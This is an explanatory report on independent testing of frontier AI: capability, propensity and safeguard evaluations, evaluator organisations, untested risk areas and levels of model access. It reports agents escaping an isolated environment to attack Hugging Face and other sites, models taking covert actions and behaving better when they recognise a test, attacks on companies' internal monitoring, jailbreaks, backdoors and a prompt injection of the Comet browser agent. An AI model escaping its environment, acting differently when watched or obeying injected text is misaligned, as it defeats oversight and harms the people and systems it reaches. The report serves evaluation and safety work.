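# Independent Testing and Public Leaderboards for AI Safety and Misuse: Impartiality, Security and Cost

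## Who tests AI systems from outside, and what they test

In third-party AI evaluation, an organisation separate from both an AI developer and its customers assesses the developer or its AI system. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities (such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computers), unwanted behaviour such as lying or cheating, and weak protection against misuse. Some report only to the developer, others publish their findings, and a few publicly rank systems. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes laws on independent verification, estimates that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. They focus mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability at the time.

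Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights secret, while developers of open-weight models publish them. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the model or make its users keep the protections switched on. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives answers. The customer never holds the weights, so the developer can record the traffic, filter it or cut a user off.

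A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, which lets testers compare models. Once the best models all score near the top, the scores no longer separate them, which evaluators call saturation. A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI systems on a common test. It usually gives each system a single number, which does not show the questions, settings and scoring rule that produced it.

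### The developer, the customer and the third party

Developers test their own models first and most. Their staff built the models and can see every part of them. Developers usually publish a summary of the results with each release, in a document called a system card.

Customers test AI systems for their own purposes. A firm that screens job applicants may care most about never missing a strong candidate, or about filtering out weak ones. This example comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Such a firm has little reason to check whether the same model would help a stranger grow a pathogen. A third-party evaluator can test for that because it neither sells the model nor depends on it for a narrower job.

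*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a developer's own assessment of its system may not be enough. First, a developer cannot foresee everything that outsiders will do with its system, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Second, the company that wants to release quickly also decides whether release is safe, and its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Public summaries also rarely give the exact test conditions, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings, so even an honest developer has trouble proving that it is honest.

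Some evidence suggests that outsiders find problems insiders miss. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, cites government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. *Updates*, the publications list of the nonprofit evaluator METR, includes two more cases. In March 2026 a METR employee reported on three weeks of attacks on part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found novel vulnerabilities in systems the companies had built to catch misbehaviour. These cases don't show how much an internal team would have found in the same time. Many of Brundage's co-authors also work for evaluators, which stand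 to gain if outside testing grows.

Outside testers usually know less about a system than its developer does. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. An outside result is more credible than the developer's in one respect but is based on less information, so a careful reader will want both.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

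A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In biology, experts might first identify the steps where people trying to make a weapon tend to get stuck. Testers then ask the model questions about laboratory protocols for those steps. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, calls this a bottleneck assessment. Testers often lower the model's safeguards for capability evaluations. Safeguards are the measures a developer puts around a model to stop harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring.

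Testers also try to bring out the model's full ability, a process known as elicitation, by giving it tools, better prompts and a larger computing budget. TIME reported in 2024 that METR, in its early tests, even gave models extra training on parts of the task. The reasoning was that a model that fails with all these advantages will very probably fail without them. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, expected this inference to weaken as models improved.

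A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do. For example, a tester might give a model a hacking exercise against a practice computer, tell it to stay inside the exercise, leave open what looks like a way out, and count the runs in which the model takes it. The tester already knows that the model can hack, and is testing whether it keeps to its limits when nothing forces it to. In a real case in 2026, agents run by OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models, for several days. Business Standard reported that hundreds of agents eventually joined in. A score for hacking ability would have shown that such an attack was feasible, but little about whether the agents would start one. Propensities are hard to measure because a model that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave better.

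A safeguard evaluation tests how well a model's protections hold against people trying to misuse it. For biology, testers might take a list of requests that the developer's policy forbids, try to get useful answers from the public version of the product, and report how often they succeeded and how much time and skill they needed. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works on most requests in a risk area. A fair test also includes harmless questions from ordinary biology, because otherwise a product that refused everything would score best.

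A model may score badly on a biology test because it does not know the answers or because it refuses to give them, and only the first suggests that it lacks dangerous knowledge. For evaluators who want the upper bound of a model's capability, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests adjusting prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals, and documenting every change. Capability and safeguard results also have to be read together, because weak safeguards matter more in a model that could help a would-be poisoner than in one that could not. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' own frameworks have staff test capability first, then add protections and test those if the model crosses a set threshold.

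Even a good capability score doesn't directly answer the question most people care about, which is whether a person with the model could do more harm than a person without it. Human uplift studies test this by comparing people who have the model's help with people who have, say, only an internet search. The International Network's guide leaves out uplift, propensity and safeguard tests. It covers automated tests, mostly of capability, on the expectation that new evaluators will begin there. It also warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score.

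### The model, the product and the company

The model tested in a laboratory usually differs somewhat from what the public uses. A deployed product adds filters, monitoring, tools and rules about who may have an account, and one model can be used in several products with different protections. A safeguard result therefore applies only to a particular product on a particular date. Brundage and colleagues think some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the system.

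Company practices are a wider subject still, and include how well the company protects its weights from theft, how it uses new models internally before release, and who has the authority to stop a launch. A model that customers never use can still cause harm, so a good test result for the public product does not show that the company is safe. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge the whole from a part examined in isolation.

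METR's publications for 2026 span this whole range. Its staff evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. METR also tested the companies' internal defences in the monitoring exercises described above, and examined Anthropic's written reasoning in its reviews of the company's risk reports. A statement that METR looked at something could refer to any of these kinds of work. Results also become less precise as the scope widens. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on evaluation, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds more sources of variance.

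The word "audit" causes some confusion, as journalists and politicians use "auditor" and "evaluator" more or less interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company, and an assessment as doing either or both. It defines an audit as a systematic assessment by a qualified party, and a frontier AI audit as one that also requires deep access to non-public information.

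### What an outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's own work by rerunning the tests, asking whether they measure what they are meant to measure, or examining the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. One example is METR's 2025 review of the methods behind OpenAI's risk experiments on gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Each form of confirmation can miss problems. A reviewer who studies only a test's design will not find errors in how staff ran it, and one who reads only documents learns how the company intended its protections to work, which may differ from how they work under stress.

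Some outside testing is meant to make a safety assessment more robust by applying different methods to the same question. The Forum's examples are METR's tasks for measuring autonomous AI research and Apollo Research's tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Attempts to defeat safeguards also count. If several parties reach similar conclusions using different methods, confidence in the result should rise, though a failure to break a safeguard may reflect the testers' limits.

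In supplementation, outside experts lend their skills to a developer. A biosecurity specialist, for example, might help design a test that the developer then uses internally. This can improve the test a good deal, but the specialist has not checked any claim about safety. A system card that mentions work with outside experts may be referring only to this kind of help, in which case readers still have only the developer's word for its safety claims.

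The scheme is useful, but it comes from the Forum, whose members are among the companies being assessed. The Forum's report describes what its members do or have considered doing "where appropriate", but does not require them to do any of it.

### The organisations

Among the nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how far models can act on their own in software, research and hacking. Apollo Research focuses on scheming. SecureBio evaluates what models can do in biology, and FAR.AI studies the robustness of AI systems and tests safeguards. Transluce investigates incidents and builds tools for understanding how AI systems behave.

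Commercial testers sell related services. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking abilities and their defences. Vals AI runs benchmarks based on professional work in fields such as law and finance. Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, also publishes leaderboards.

Governments also have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examines frontier models for serious risks, often before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, CAISI's task since June 2025 has been to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

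Other bodies mainly set standards or coordinate.

- The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025 it issued AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of an independent evaluation.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that wants auditing of frontier AI to become effective and universal, in the words of its co-founder Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*.
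- MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics that produces shared benchmarks.
- The Frontier Model Forum speaks for developers and is not itself a third party.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts twelve member organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and argues that many are less separate from industry than they appear, because they share staff, funders and career paths with one another and with the AI companies.

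### From ARC Evals to the White House

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral body should be developing evaluations. She started alone, within the Alignment Research Center, and called the project ARC Evals. It first studied whether a model could copy itself across the internet and earn the money to keep running. The project became an independent nonprofit called METR in December 2023. A few months later it had 20 employees and was, according to TIME, the only safety-testing organisation to have worked with leading AI companies.

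At a British summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that developers of the most powerful AI systems have a responsibility to test them. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that "the evals are not ready."

In 2024 the commitments became more specific but stayed voluntary. At a summit in Seoul that May, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include internal and external red-teaming, meaning organised attempts to make a system fail or misbehave. In August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's institute access to major new models before and after release. The government institutes formed their international network in November. None of these steps required a company to give outside testers access. When AVERI launched in January 2026, The Decoder quoted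 Brundage as saying that the leading companies still "kind of write their own rules".

In 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked the websites of real businesses and governments, and the heads of leading companies then committed to independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, welcomed calls by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk to place outside evaluators inside the companies. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk staff, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

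On 29 September, the White House endorsed outside evaluators in a voluntary accord with six companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They will recruit from a very small pool. METR had only around 35 employees, according to a count Business Standard cited that autumn, and Barnes said it was struggling to find enough researchers.

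## Which risks, companies and stages go untested

An evaluator with a small staff and a few weeks needs to know what others have already tested. It can map this on a coverage grid, with risk areas down the side, developers across the top, and a separate layer for each stage of a model's life (training, internal use, release and later updates). Each cell lists any outside organisations that have tested that combination. The empty cells are candidates for the next test, though some are much better than others.

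The fullest public source for such a grid is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collects evidence on nine developers. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The Institute searched public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, but the Institute could not check what they told it. Seven outside experts then graded each company. They graded risk assessment as a whole, so the evidence sheets are more useful here than the grades.

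The first table shows who tested each company's flagship model before release. "No entry" means the index lists no outside evaluator, and "none" means the company said it had commissioned no tests.

| Risk area | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) | Z.ai (GLM-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | No entry | SecureBio, CAISI | Tested | SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | None |
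| Hacking | UK AISI | Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI | Tested | Irregular | None |
| Deception and loss of control | UK AISI | Apollo Research | Tested | Apollo Research | None |
| Automated AI research | No entry | METR, but not on this model | Risk of sabotage only | No entry | None |
| Manipulation of people | No entry | No entry | Tested | No entry | None |

Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as its evaluators, but the index does not show which of them tested what. Some cells are also borderline. Anthropic had eleven experts probe Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and chemistry, and ran one test in partnership with the company Dyno Therapeutics, but the index does not count either as third-party testing. Meta's four biology partners helped design tests and interpret results, so part of their work was advice rather than an independent check.

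The second table covers the other stages. Its monitoring entries come from METR's publications, and the rest come from the index. A bug bounty is a reward a company offers to outsiders who find flaws.

| Developer | Training | Internal use | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No entry | A METR employee attacked part of its monitoring | Private bounty for jailbreaks |
| OpenAI | No entry | METR and Redwood Research staff attacked its monitoring; outside model tests ended after wide internal use | Two-month bounty for biology jailbreaks |
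| Google DeepMind | No entry | No entry | Open bounty for flaws in AI products |
| Meta | No entry | Outside model tests ended before wide internal use | Bounty for privacy and security flaws |
| Z.ai | No entry | None | No public bounty |

An empty cell is weak evidence that nobody ran a test. On the index's separate indicator for independent review of a company's own safety evaluations, all nine developers are marked "Not Mentioned", even though METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The indicator covers only what each company published about one flagship model, so it leaves out work on other models or documents.

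A filled cell in the grid can also mislead, because it may record only a capability test or only a safeguard test. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2025) found that most companies reported only one of the two. In its tests, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A grid that recorded only the capability test would have shown the two models as equally risky.

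### Risks that outsiders seldom test

The January 2026 review by Brundage and colleagues describes outside assessment as of December 2025. They cite published work where it exists and otherwise rely on their own experience, so the review is closer to an expert account than to a tally. They found that when developers share non-public information with evaluators, the tests mostly cover biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking abilities, and deception. Evaluators rarely look at how companies make decisions about risk, and the reviewers knew of no explicit outside assessment of any company's safety culture.

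Controls that span a whole platform also get little testing. A user may split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and send them from several accounts, and a test of the model alone will not show whether the company would notice. Evaluators can't easily test this with special access either, because they need to see how the company treats an ordinary customer. They need legal protection for breaking the terms of use more than they need special access.

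Harm to users themselves, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm, gets less attention than weapons do. Brundage and colleagues list it among the four kinds of risk that an audit should cover, but found that company policies include it only in part. The Future of Life Institute notes that families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides. According to the previous edition of the institute's report, Microsoft's red team examined psychosocial harms in GPT-5 before its release, but Microsoft is not really a third party because it is a large shareholder in OpenAI.

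Developers and outside evaluators divide the work differently when it comes to wider social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 sources published afterwards, mostly by outsiders, across seven subjects including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of people who label data. On a scale of 0 to 3 for detail, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Some of that gap must come from how the sources were selected, because the outside papers had to be peer-reviewed, and journals and conferences demand detail. The study also found that outsiders cover bias well but can do little on energy use or labour, where only the developer has the data. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned labour.

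Every grid also leaves out risks that nobody has thought to list. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

### What companies have promised

Past tests show little about whether a company will allow the next one. Its safety framework, the published policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks, is a better guide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not simply due to an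 impossible standard.

Independent checking was among the weakest areas. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which is easier to promise than an external one. Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which let a company skip a step without breaking its commitments. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), many frameworks similarly provide for third-party evaluations only where appropriate.

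The scores measure companies' written frameworks, and their practice can be better or worse. Anthropic's framework scored highest, but Meta and OpenAI both used more outside evaluators than Anthropic did for the models in the grid.

### Models used only inside companies

Developers use new models internally, often for weeks or months, before releasing them to customers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that internal use becomes a separate risk once a model is good at hacking, because a model inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research might then succeed. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face without any customer's involvement.

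OpenAI nevertheless completed its outside tests only after broad internal deployment. It could still use the results to decide on the public release, but not to decide whether to let staff use the model widely. Meta reported completing outside tests of Muse Spark before broad internal deployment, so testing first is feasible for at least one company and one model.

Testing the model earlier would solve only part of the problem, because what a model can do inside a company depends on which systems it can reach and who is watching. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that most outside evaluators have never had access to developers' live internal systems, so they struggle to judge the safeguards there. METR's attacks on monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI are exceptions, and its newer access at Anthropic should allow more testing. The index lists no comparable outside check on internal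 safeguards for the other three developers in the grid.

### Products changed after testing

A developer can change a product without announcing a new model, for instance by training the model a little further, altering how several copies work together, or making it cheaper to run. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers swap in a weaker version when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone. Outsiders seldom get early access to such updates.

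Google DeepMind, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that the model card summary did not mention them. For its safety framework, the company regarded the earlier Gemini 3 Pro as its last new flagship. The changes may well have been harmless, but an outsider would have had no way to know about them. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the same version they tested, but that answer concerns their own final tests, not those of outside testers such as UK AISI, which worked on a pre-release copy of Claude Opus 4.7.

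Bug bounties continue after release, but they reward people for finding a flaw and do not measure whether a product has become safer or less safe. One automated tool that can help, stampr-AI, checks through the API whether a model's characteristic responses have changed, so an evaluator would at least know when an old result needs repeating.

The gap is wider for products that other firms build on a model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 prominent agents and found no information on third-party testing for 23 of them. It found documented tests for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Almost all 30 run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which outsiders may have tested. But a test of the model alone would not cover an agent such as Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, which gives users little chance to step in while it acts. Security researchers found in 2025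 that an attacker could give Comet commands through text on a malicious web page.

### Developers with little or no outside testing

Five of the nine developers in the index have no identifiable outside tests before release. Z.ai said it commissioned none for GLM-5. The Future of Life Institute found no public mention of any for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and xAI did not specify any in its system card. The other four companies did not answer the survey, and some may have commissioned tests without publicising them.

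A company's position can change quickly. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute had no information on outside testing of Meta's Llama 4, but eight organisations worked on testing Meta's later model, Muse Spark. xAI moved in the opposite direction over the same period, having earlier reported that it gave unnamed evaluators more than five weeks with Grok 4. Z.ai had reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is under the industry ministry, evaluated GLM-4.6 for general safety issues. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release. They may not have known of Z.ai's statement, which is a survey answer and does not include results.

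Outsiders do test Chinese models after release. Reuel and colleagues found that American models had the most outside evaluations and Chinese models the second most, and they think popularity explains most of this. Outsiders mainly neglect models from countries with few users and few researchers. Open weights also make testing after release easier, because nobody needs the developer's permission. But a test after release is too late to prevent the release, and open weights can't be recalled. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones, but so far it seems to happen less often.

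### The reasons developers give

Lack of time is one explanation, since outside evaluators often get only days or weeks and a developer racing its competitors will not readily add months. This is a fair reason not to retest every small update by hand, but it does not explain why a company would have no outside test at all. OpenAI had at least five outside organisations test GPT-5.5 before releasing it. Some of that testing overlapped with work OpenAI was doing anyway, because it was already using the model widely when the tests ended.

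Companies also cite secrecy. OpenAI puts results from the pre-release period under a confidentiality agreement, and some details of biology or hacking tests should stay private. Still, Brundage and colleagues judge that legitimate secrecy accounts for only part of what companies withhold. Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators for Gemini 2.5 Pro but named three for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the names had not needed protecting. The case for secrecy is weaker still for a developer about to publish its model's weights, although its training data and methods may remain secret. Data laws in China and export controls in the United States can also keep foreign evaluators from accessing Chinese developers' systems that run on company servers.

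The shortage of qualified testers is the most convincing reason. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on testing frontier AI for safety. They doubt evaluators could immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the deepest kind of audit, but think broad coverage at a more basic level is probably achievable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies go without an outside evaluator if they cannot find one after reasonable efforts. Meta has eight partners, which suggests that a company that looks hard can find evaluators. A company that relies on the exception should be able to list the evaluators it approached and the terms it offered.

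Incentives probably matter more than any of these. One employee of a commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." This was one of ten interviews, and the subject was social impact rather than weapons or hacking. But incentives would explain why companies facing the same deadlines and shortage of testers behave so differently.

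### Choosing the next test

An evaluator can rank the empty cells by how bad the harm could be, whether anyone independent has tested for it, and whether the result could still change a decision. A fourth team testing OpenAI's flagship for hacking might catch a mistake that Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI all made, but it will usually add less than a first outside biology test of a capable open-weight model. The evaluator can run that test on the published weights even if the developer won't cooperate, and the result can still inform governments and the developer's next release.

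Repeating an old test on an updated product is cheaper than designing a new one and allows a direct comparison with the earlier result. For agents, it makes sense to test the underlying models first, because one result is relevant to many products, and then the few agents that act with the least supervision. Internal use and company governance are among the least tested areas in the grid, but examining them properly requires the company's consent. They therefore suit evaluators who already have a working relationship with a developer. Newcomers will learn more from testing public products and open-weight models.

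## Getting access to a model and to the company behind it

Anyone with an account can test a public product, and anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model. An evaluator needs the developer's consent for almost everything else. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer can grant into three categories: access to the model, information about it, and time.

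An evaluator with black-box access sees only a model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, and white-box access adds the weights and inner workings. Even white-box access doesn't show how the developer uses and supervises the model, so a few evaluators have begun working inside developers' offices.

More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. Access to some internal signals saves time because an evaluator needs fewer runs to reach a reliable result. But an evaluator with only four days will get little use out of a detailed file on the training data.

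### Testing a public product without permission

An uninvited tester has the same access as any customer. This access is well suited to testing safeguards, for example by measuring how many forbidden requests got useful answers through ordinary accounts on certain dates, and what share of the total they made up. It is poorly suited to testing capability, because refusals and filters hide what the underlying model can do. Charnock and colleagues add that caps on the number of requests may leave too few runs for a statistically sound result. The test also comes too late to influence the release. The developer risks bad publicity, and perhaps the publication of a flaw before a fix is available.

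The tester often risks more than the developer does. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, and a serious safeguard test consists mostly of such attempts. A company that notices the test can close the account halfway through or threaten to sue. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* summarises a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for a legal and technical "safe harbour", which would protect researchers who act in good faith from legal reprisal and from losing their accounts. The idea has a precedent in computer security, where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their published policy as authorised and promise not to sue the researcher.

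Deciding who qualifies is hard because a company can't easily tell a researcher's forbidden request from a criminal's, and people with bad intentions would claim the protection too. Researchers could register in advance, but then the company would know which accounts belonged to testers, and the test would no longer show how it treats ordinary customers. It probably makes more sense to grant the protection after researchers report what they did. That still wouldn't help a researcher whose account was closed by an automatic filter early in the testing, unless the company agreed to restore it.

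Invited evaluators have an easier time because their contract can include a safe harbour. It would cover the agreed tests and lapse if the evaluators went beyond them.

### Testing before release

Before a release, developers usually give evaluators API access to a version of the model. If the evaluators find a dangerous ability or a jailbreak, the developer can still add protections or postpone the launch. If they find nothing, this shows only that one team, using its particular methods, found no such problem in the time it had. No team can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, and another team with better prompts might have succeeded. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box tests have also been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The developer's main risks are a leak about an unreleased product and a delay to the launch.

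Black-box access is more useful when it includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This can show that a model failed a task because it refused or held back rather than because it lacked the skill. Rivalry between companies evidently doesn't rule out such access, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

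Capability evaluations often need a version with lowered safeguards as well. The developer can switch off the filters that screen requests and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This still counts as black-box access if the evaluator sees only outputs. The results come closer to an upper bound on what the model could do if its protections failed. To find out what a customer could get out of the product, the evaluator has to repeat the requests on the public version. The developer takes a larger risk with this kind of access, because a dishonest evaluator, or a thief with an evaluator's password, would have a model that would help with an attack.

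By July 2026 evaluators were finding it harder to use the access they had. Some of those interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single API connection with other testers and soon reached its cap on requests, so they could not finish large tests. The article does not report how many evaluators had these problems. Short testing periods were not new, as Anthropic had given outside evaluators about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think that in three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, and so tend to find only the obvious problems.

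Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the limits on testing to the fact that companies don't have to share their models, so "you have to stay on their good side," as he told Axios. An evaluator can therefore ask for another two weeks but can't insist on it. It can still publish the number of days and the request limit alongside its results, so that readers don't mistake a brief test for a thorough one.

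### Looking inside the model

With grey-box access, an evaluator might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, or the score that a safety filter gives to a request. If a model produces a dangerous answer once in ten thousand attempts, a few hundred runs will probably miss it, but the probabilities may show that the model can produce it. Some developers also let evaluators fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning may bring back an ability that safety training suppressed. With these methods, evaluators can be more confident about the most a model can do, although they can't prove that it lacks an ability. But this access also reveals more about the model. An evaluator can use the probabilities to work out parts of its design, such as its size, and a leaked record of successful fine-tuning would help an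 attacker.

White-box access adds the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it produces an answer. Evaluators can search them for signs that the model recognises a test or is hiding an ability. They can also change the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes. In research on open models, these methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such methods on a closed-weight model. Developers worry that evaluators could use this access to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators run their analyses there.

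White-box results can also be misread. An internal pattern that researchers label "deception" may reflect something else, and a clean result covers only the patterns they know how to look for.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that testers need white-box access because a model's outputs can be misleading when it recognizes that it is being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Testers could not have run either experiment through a standard black-box connection, which does not let them edit the model's reasoning.

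Test awareness also doesn't always appear in a model's written output. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview and found unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of bad behaviour increased somewhat.

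Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and the activations. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested in its own evaluations, outsiders should be able to use the same method. More generally, outside evaluators should get the same access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

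The argument establishes the problem somewhat more convincingly than it supports the remedy. The o3 experiment shows that test awareness affects results, but it required control over the model's written reasoning, not access to its activations. The evidence for activations comes mostly from Anthropic's work on its own models. Apollo also advises evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and materially affects black-box results, which goes further than these figures justify. Apollo specialises in this kind of testing, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Its proposal for equal access is still attractive, because a company will struggle to call a method too dangerous to share when its own staff use it routinely. However, a developer that never looks inside its own models would have nothing to share.

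### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union has tried to standardize some of this. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The chapter's drafters assumed that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

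At a minimum, a company that signs the Code must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It also commits to lighter tests throughout the model's life, but these need not meet the Code's detailed standards for evaluations.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories to the Code must have independent outsiders with relevant expertise evaluate their models for systemic risk. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. Where appropriate to the risk and the method, evaluation teams should also get information such as the training data, earlier test results and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).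 The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

A company can do without outside evaluators if the model has already proved comparably safe, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The first exemption is sensible for a small update, but a lot depends on how the company shows that the models are comparable. Companies could come to use the second routinely while evaluators are scarce.

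The Code calls for "appropriate" measures but does not specify how much access that means. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to fill this gap and matched each to a standard of practice named in the Code. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
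| Access to the model | Black-box, with chains of thought, helpful-only versions, versions saved during training, and filters that can be switched off | Grey-box: fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model selects its words, and filter responses | White-box: activations, custom training methods and full access to filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Methods behind internal tests, settings used when the model runs | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
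| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
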